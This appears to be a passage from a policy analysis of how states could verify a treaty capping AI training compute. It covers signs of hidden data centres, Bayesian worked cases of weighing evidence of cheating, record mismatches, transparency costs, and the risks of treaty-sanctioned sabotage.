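| Chips | Power | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 8 hours | 3.3 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3.3 days | 33 days | Probably fairly easy |
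| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 33 days | 11 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 11 months | 9 years | May be quite difficult |

Scher and colleagues assume each chip does almost three times as much useful work, so their times are shorter. They calculate that 10,000 chips would pass the draft's limit in 1.2 days, well before the five days the accused state has to answer a question.

Such short timelines encourage worst-case reading. Monitors who notice a suspicious site on day 20 of a 33-day run have 13 days left, and may believe it will be too late to act after that.

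Exceeding the cap would not necessarily be a disaster, though. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous. If the danger began at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 10,000 chips would need nine years to reach it, so monitors would have time to ask questions before acting. That margin would shrink as developers learned to get the same ability from less compute, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that had needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about four months on the same chips. This is one reason they also want to restrict research.

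A low cap therefore gives monitors more time before real danger, but it also makes smaller sites matter. With a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a 1,000-chip site could break the agreement in 33 days while using about as much electricity as 1,100 homes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls.

### What each sign could mean

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | A check that could help |
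|---|---|---|---|
| High power draw at an undeclared site | Factory, cryptocurrency mine or ordinary data centre | Hidden AI data centre | Short visit |
| Heavy cooling equipment | Ordinary data centre or cold store | Hidden AI data centre | Short visit |
| Large chip purchases | More customers, or replacement of old chips | Stockpiling for a forbidden run | Match serial numbers to declared sites |
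| Missing chips | Breakage, theft or a careless register | Diversion to a secret site | Repair and scrap records |
| Steady load | Scientific simulation, or bulk work with no daily peaks | Large training run | Re-run a sample of the recorded work |
| Varying load | Customers who are busier by day | Training run with interruptions | Re-run a sample of the recorded work |
| Refused visit | Military or commercial secrets | A violation that inspectors would see | Offer a restricted visit |
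| Record that fails to match | Hardware fault or software difference | Falsified record | Repeat the test, and test neighbouring records |

Both steady and varying power loads can come from either permitted or banned work. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what chips are doing from power use alone if a state was trying to hide it. It would be easier if inspectors could briefly see the code, because they could then learn what the load looks like for work they had identified.

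They also suggest removing some of the ambiguity in advance. Training a large system requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If the agreement limited the speed of the connections between small groups of chips, the chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large system together. Inspectors would then check the cables, which is easier than interpreting a power curve.

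Not knowing where a chip is should be treated as very weak evidence of a violation. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but public research has not located about 17 million of these chips, and their owners are not breaking a compute cap, because none exists.

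Missing chips would be especially hard to interpret in China. Companies there that obtained smuggled chips have a reason to keep them off any register that American officials could read, even if they use them only for lawful work. The Chinese government might not know about all of them. A negotiated amnesty for earlier smuggling would remove the companies' reason to hide these chips, and chips still missing afterwards would be stronger evidence of cheating. Scher and colleagues propose paying owners who bring their chips into monitored buildings, which could serve a similar purpose.

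### A worked case

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A state has declared a data centre with 10,000 chips, which it says it uses to serve customers. Its rivals think there is a 3% chance that it is cheating. The site's power use then stays level for two weeks, without the daily peaks that customers would cause. An inventory finds 400 chips missing, and the state refuses to let inspectors in. All the numbers are invented.

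| Sign | Probability if cheating | Probability if complying | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Missing chips | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Refused visit | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 24. The prior odds of 3 to 97 become 72 to 97, or a probability of about 43%.

But a batch of chips may have failed. If engineers removed them for repair before anyone updated the register, and the remaining chips ran at full capacity to keep up with the work, one breakdown would explain both the missing chips and the steady load. If such breakdowns make compliant sites show the two signs together 4.8% of the time, instead of the 2% that independence implies, the ratio for the pair is 24 divided by 4.8, or 5, instead of 12. Including the refused visit, the combined ratio is 10, and the probability of cheating is about 24%.

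Out of 1,000 sites in this position, 30 would be cheating, and about four of those would show all three signs. Among the 970 compliant sites, about six would show all three if the signs were independent, and about 14 if breakdowns linked the first two.

A government with a 20% threshold, which treats a miss as four times as bad as a false accusation, would accuse on either figure. On the lower figure, it would make about 14 false accusations for every four correct ones. A government with a 40% threshold, which treats a miss as one and a half times as bad, would accuse only if it assumed the signs were independent. To check that assumption, it could ask the operators of its own data centres how often breakdowns produce both signs.

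The prior matters as much as the signs, and nobody has a record of compute treaties from which to estimate one.

| Prior probability of cheating | Signs independent | First two share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 43% | 24% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% |

Worst-case reading could distort any of these numbers, but most easily the ratio for the refusal. If analysts set that ratio at 10, the 24% would rise to 61%.

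### Fault or cheating?

If inspectors re-run a recorded job on their own computers and get a different answer, the state may have falsified the record, or something may have gone wrong on either side. Baker and colleagues list several innocent causes. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips do not always add in the same order. Some models also handle a question differently depending on which other questions are processed with it. Agreed settings can remove most of these differences.

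Hardware errors are rarer. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, 100,000 chips running for 33 days would have about two errors. Nobody can eliminate such errors, so the parties have to know how many to expect.

Imagine that inspectors re-run 10,000 jobs a month and that tests before the treaty took effect showed about ten innocent mismatches in that number. Imagine also that a state hiding a forbidden run would have to falsify enough records to add another ten. If mismatches occur independently, the likelihood ratio for seeing *n* of them is:

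2<sup>*n*</sup> × *e*<sup>−10</sup>

A month with 20 mismatches gives a ratio of about 48, which is strong evidence of cheating. A month with 14 gives a ratio of about 0.7, which slightly favours innocence, because 14 is more than usual but a cheating state would probably have produced still more. An inspector who reported every month above ten as "suspicious" would wrongly count the 14 mismatches as evidence of cheating.

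Faults also come in clusters, because one bad software update can spoil many records at once. If there is a 2% chance in any month that an update doubles the usual number of mismatches, the ratio for 20 mismatches falls from 48 to about 25. Inspectors could check for a cluster by seeing whether the mismatches began on one day or came from machines with the same software. They need to do this before anyone makes an accusation, because a cheating state can call any mismatch a fault and a suspicious rival can call it cheating.

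Even a confirmed violation may not be the government's doing. Scher distinguishes secret state projects from established companies and from individual researchers acting against the law. Under the draft treaty, a state that discovers a forbidden run on its territory has to stop it and report it. A rival could therefore begin by saying it has evidence of a forbidden run at a particular site, without accusing the government of ordering it. An innocent government would have a reason to investigate, and the government's reaction would be useful evidence.

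### What an accused state could offer

Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the accused state for clarification and, if that fails, investigating the specific site or people in question. If the state cooperates, inspectors could then see more than the agreement normally allows. An innocent state can help in several ways.

An inventory would resolve the question about missing chips. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the makers' sales records, and the state could show them the broken chips. The draft treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. This would give owners a reason to keep good records, but it would also make careless recycling a breach. Other states should not mistake such a breach for evidence of a forbidden run.

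Sampled records would be more persuasive if the accuser chose the sample. If a state had falsified 1% of a site's records, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Inspectors could re-run the sampled computations inside a building that both sides had secured, on computers that reported only whether each record matched. But records can clear only the chips they cover, so they do not help with a suspicion about hidden ones.

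A managed visit lets inspectors see what they need while the host covers unrelated equipment. In the worked case, suppose the state refused an open visit but offered a managed one that would expose a real violation 70% of the time. If the inspectors found nothing, the probability of cheating would fall from 24% to about 8%, or from 43% to about 18%. Either result is below both governments' thresholds.

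The state could also switch the chips off while the inspectors worked. Baker and colleagues include such precautionary pauses for extreme cases and warn that they could be expensive. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a ten-day pause of 10,000 chips would cost about $5 million. That is little compared with the damage from a false public charge, though pausing a whole country's data centres would cost far more. A pause also removes the need to hurry, at least for the chips inspectors can see.

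Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, to deter a state from building up a real violation out of many ambiguous ones. These are harder to defend, because if governments imposed a small penalty for every site that looked like the one in the worked case, about three-quarters of the penalties would fall on states that had complied.

### What openness would cost

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their computers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one group of chips may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of reports containing only totals might show how often the laboratory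 runs experiments. The monitor could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

Daley describes how this can escalate. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rivals less sure that it is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the state's fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can worsen the problem because it also extracts more secrets. He proposes that monitoring systems separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way the inspected state can check for itself. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also treats the conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements it examines.

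The draft treaty would worsen this conflict for most countries. Its technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that both could check compliance. A third country that opened a data centre to inspectors would in effect be opening it to two foreign intelligence services, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt than in the worked case, which used a ratio of 2.

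### Sabotage, and what happens if the suspicion is wrong

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would also allow "Protective Actions" if there were "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence or was about to. These include cyberattacks to sabotage the work, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, they are meant as a last resort after questions and sanctions have failed. The state that acts has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and other parties promise not to retaliate if it meets the conditions.

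The authors argue that states would probably use force against such a threat anyway, and that a written rule would deter cheats and limit abuse. This is the best argument for the article. Timing also matters, because sabotage does little after a run ends and someone has copied the finished model.

The draft does not say how probable a violation must be for the evidence to count as credible. If states attacked every site that looked like the one in the worked case, they would destroy about 14 lawful data centres for every four forbidden projects they stopped. A 24% probability of a violation might justify a private question, and perhaps a pause, but a strike could kill people and start a war.

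The treaty's council would review each action afterwards and could call for sanctions against a state that had acted without good reason. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The article provides no compensation for the victim of a mistake.

A mistaken attack would also damage the monitoring system. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips in declared buildings are easier to disable, but an innocent state's entries in the register also become a list of targets. If an attacker destroyed a lawful site on that list, other compliant states would have a reason to stop declaring theirs, much as Iran restricted inspections after the bombing of its nuclear plants.

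Covert sabotage can make suspected violations harder to judge. The victim of a cyberattack sees chips failing and records that no longer match, but may not know whether the cause is a technical fault or an attack. Inspectors may take the mismatched records as a sign that the victim is cheating. An attacker acting on a false suspicion could therefore create what looks like new evidence for it.

Reversible measures would do less harm because the parties could undo a mistake. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. A licence that the parties could restore would be safer than a permanent switch or a bomb. A government might still use such a tool to gain an advantage over a rival. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties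 to approve any use of monitoring tools that can also be used for enforcement.

### The case that cheating would be easy to spot

Many of these researchers are more optimistic about detection than the worked case implies. Daley calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that leaves evidence before the model is finished. Scher and colleagues point out that a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if this worked, monitors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Harack and colleagues think that with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even if developers learn to train large systems across many small sites.

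Several independent layers would also reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of Baker and colleagues' six layers catches a cheat half the time and wrongly flags a compliant state 2% of the time. If one flag were enough for a charge, monitors would catch 98% of cheats but accuse 11% of compliant states. If they required two flags, they would still catch 89% of cheats and accuse only 0.6% of compliant states. A charge would then have a likelihood ratio of more than 150, compared with 10 for the three signs in the worked case.

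Layers that share a source would reduce errors less. For example, if intelligence officers heard about a site from a whistleblower, the two-flag rule would count the whistleblower's claim twice.

Whistleblowers would probably be most useful against long projects. If a secret project employed 500 people and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report would be 92% within a year but only 20% within 33 days. Building a hidden site takes longer than the run itself, which gives people more time to report it. Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That would protect honest ones, but it could also tempt people to invent stories, as Curveball apparently did. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when independent evidence confirms the report, and governments could likewise wait for such evidence before making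 accusations.

The optimists' case is strongest for sites with at least 10,000 chips. Scher, who wants strict limits on AI research, says he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of about eight chips in the world. He cites a study of two leading models, which found that about half of the improvements behind them were developed with less computing power than eight chips provide. A group that small could not complete a forbidden training run in any useful time, so missing small groups matters much less for a cap on training than for a ban on research.
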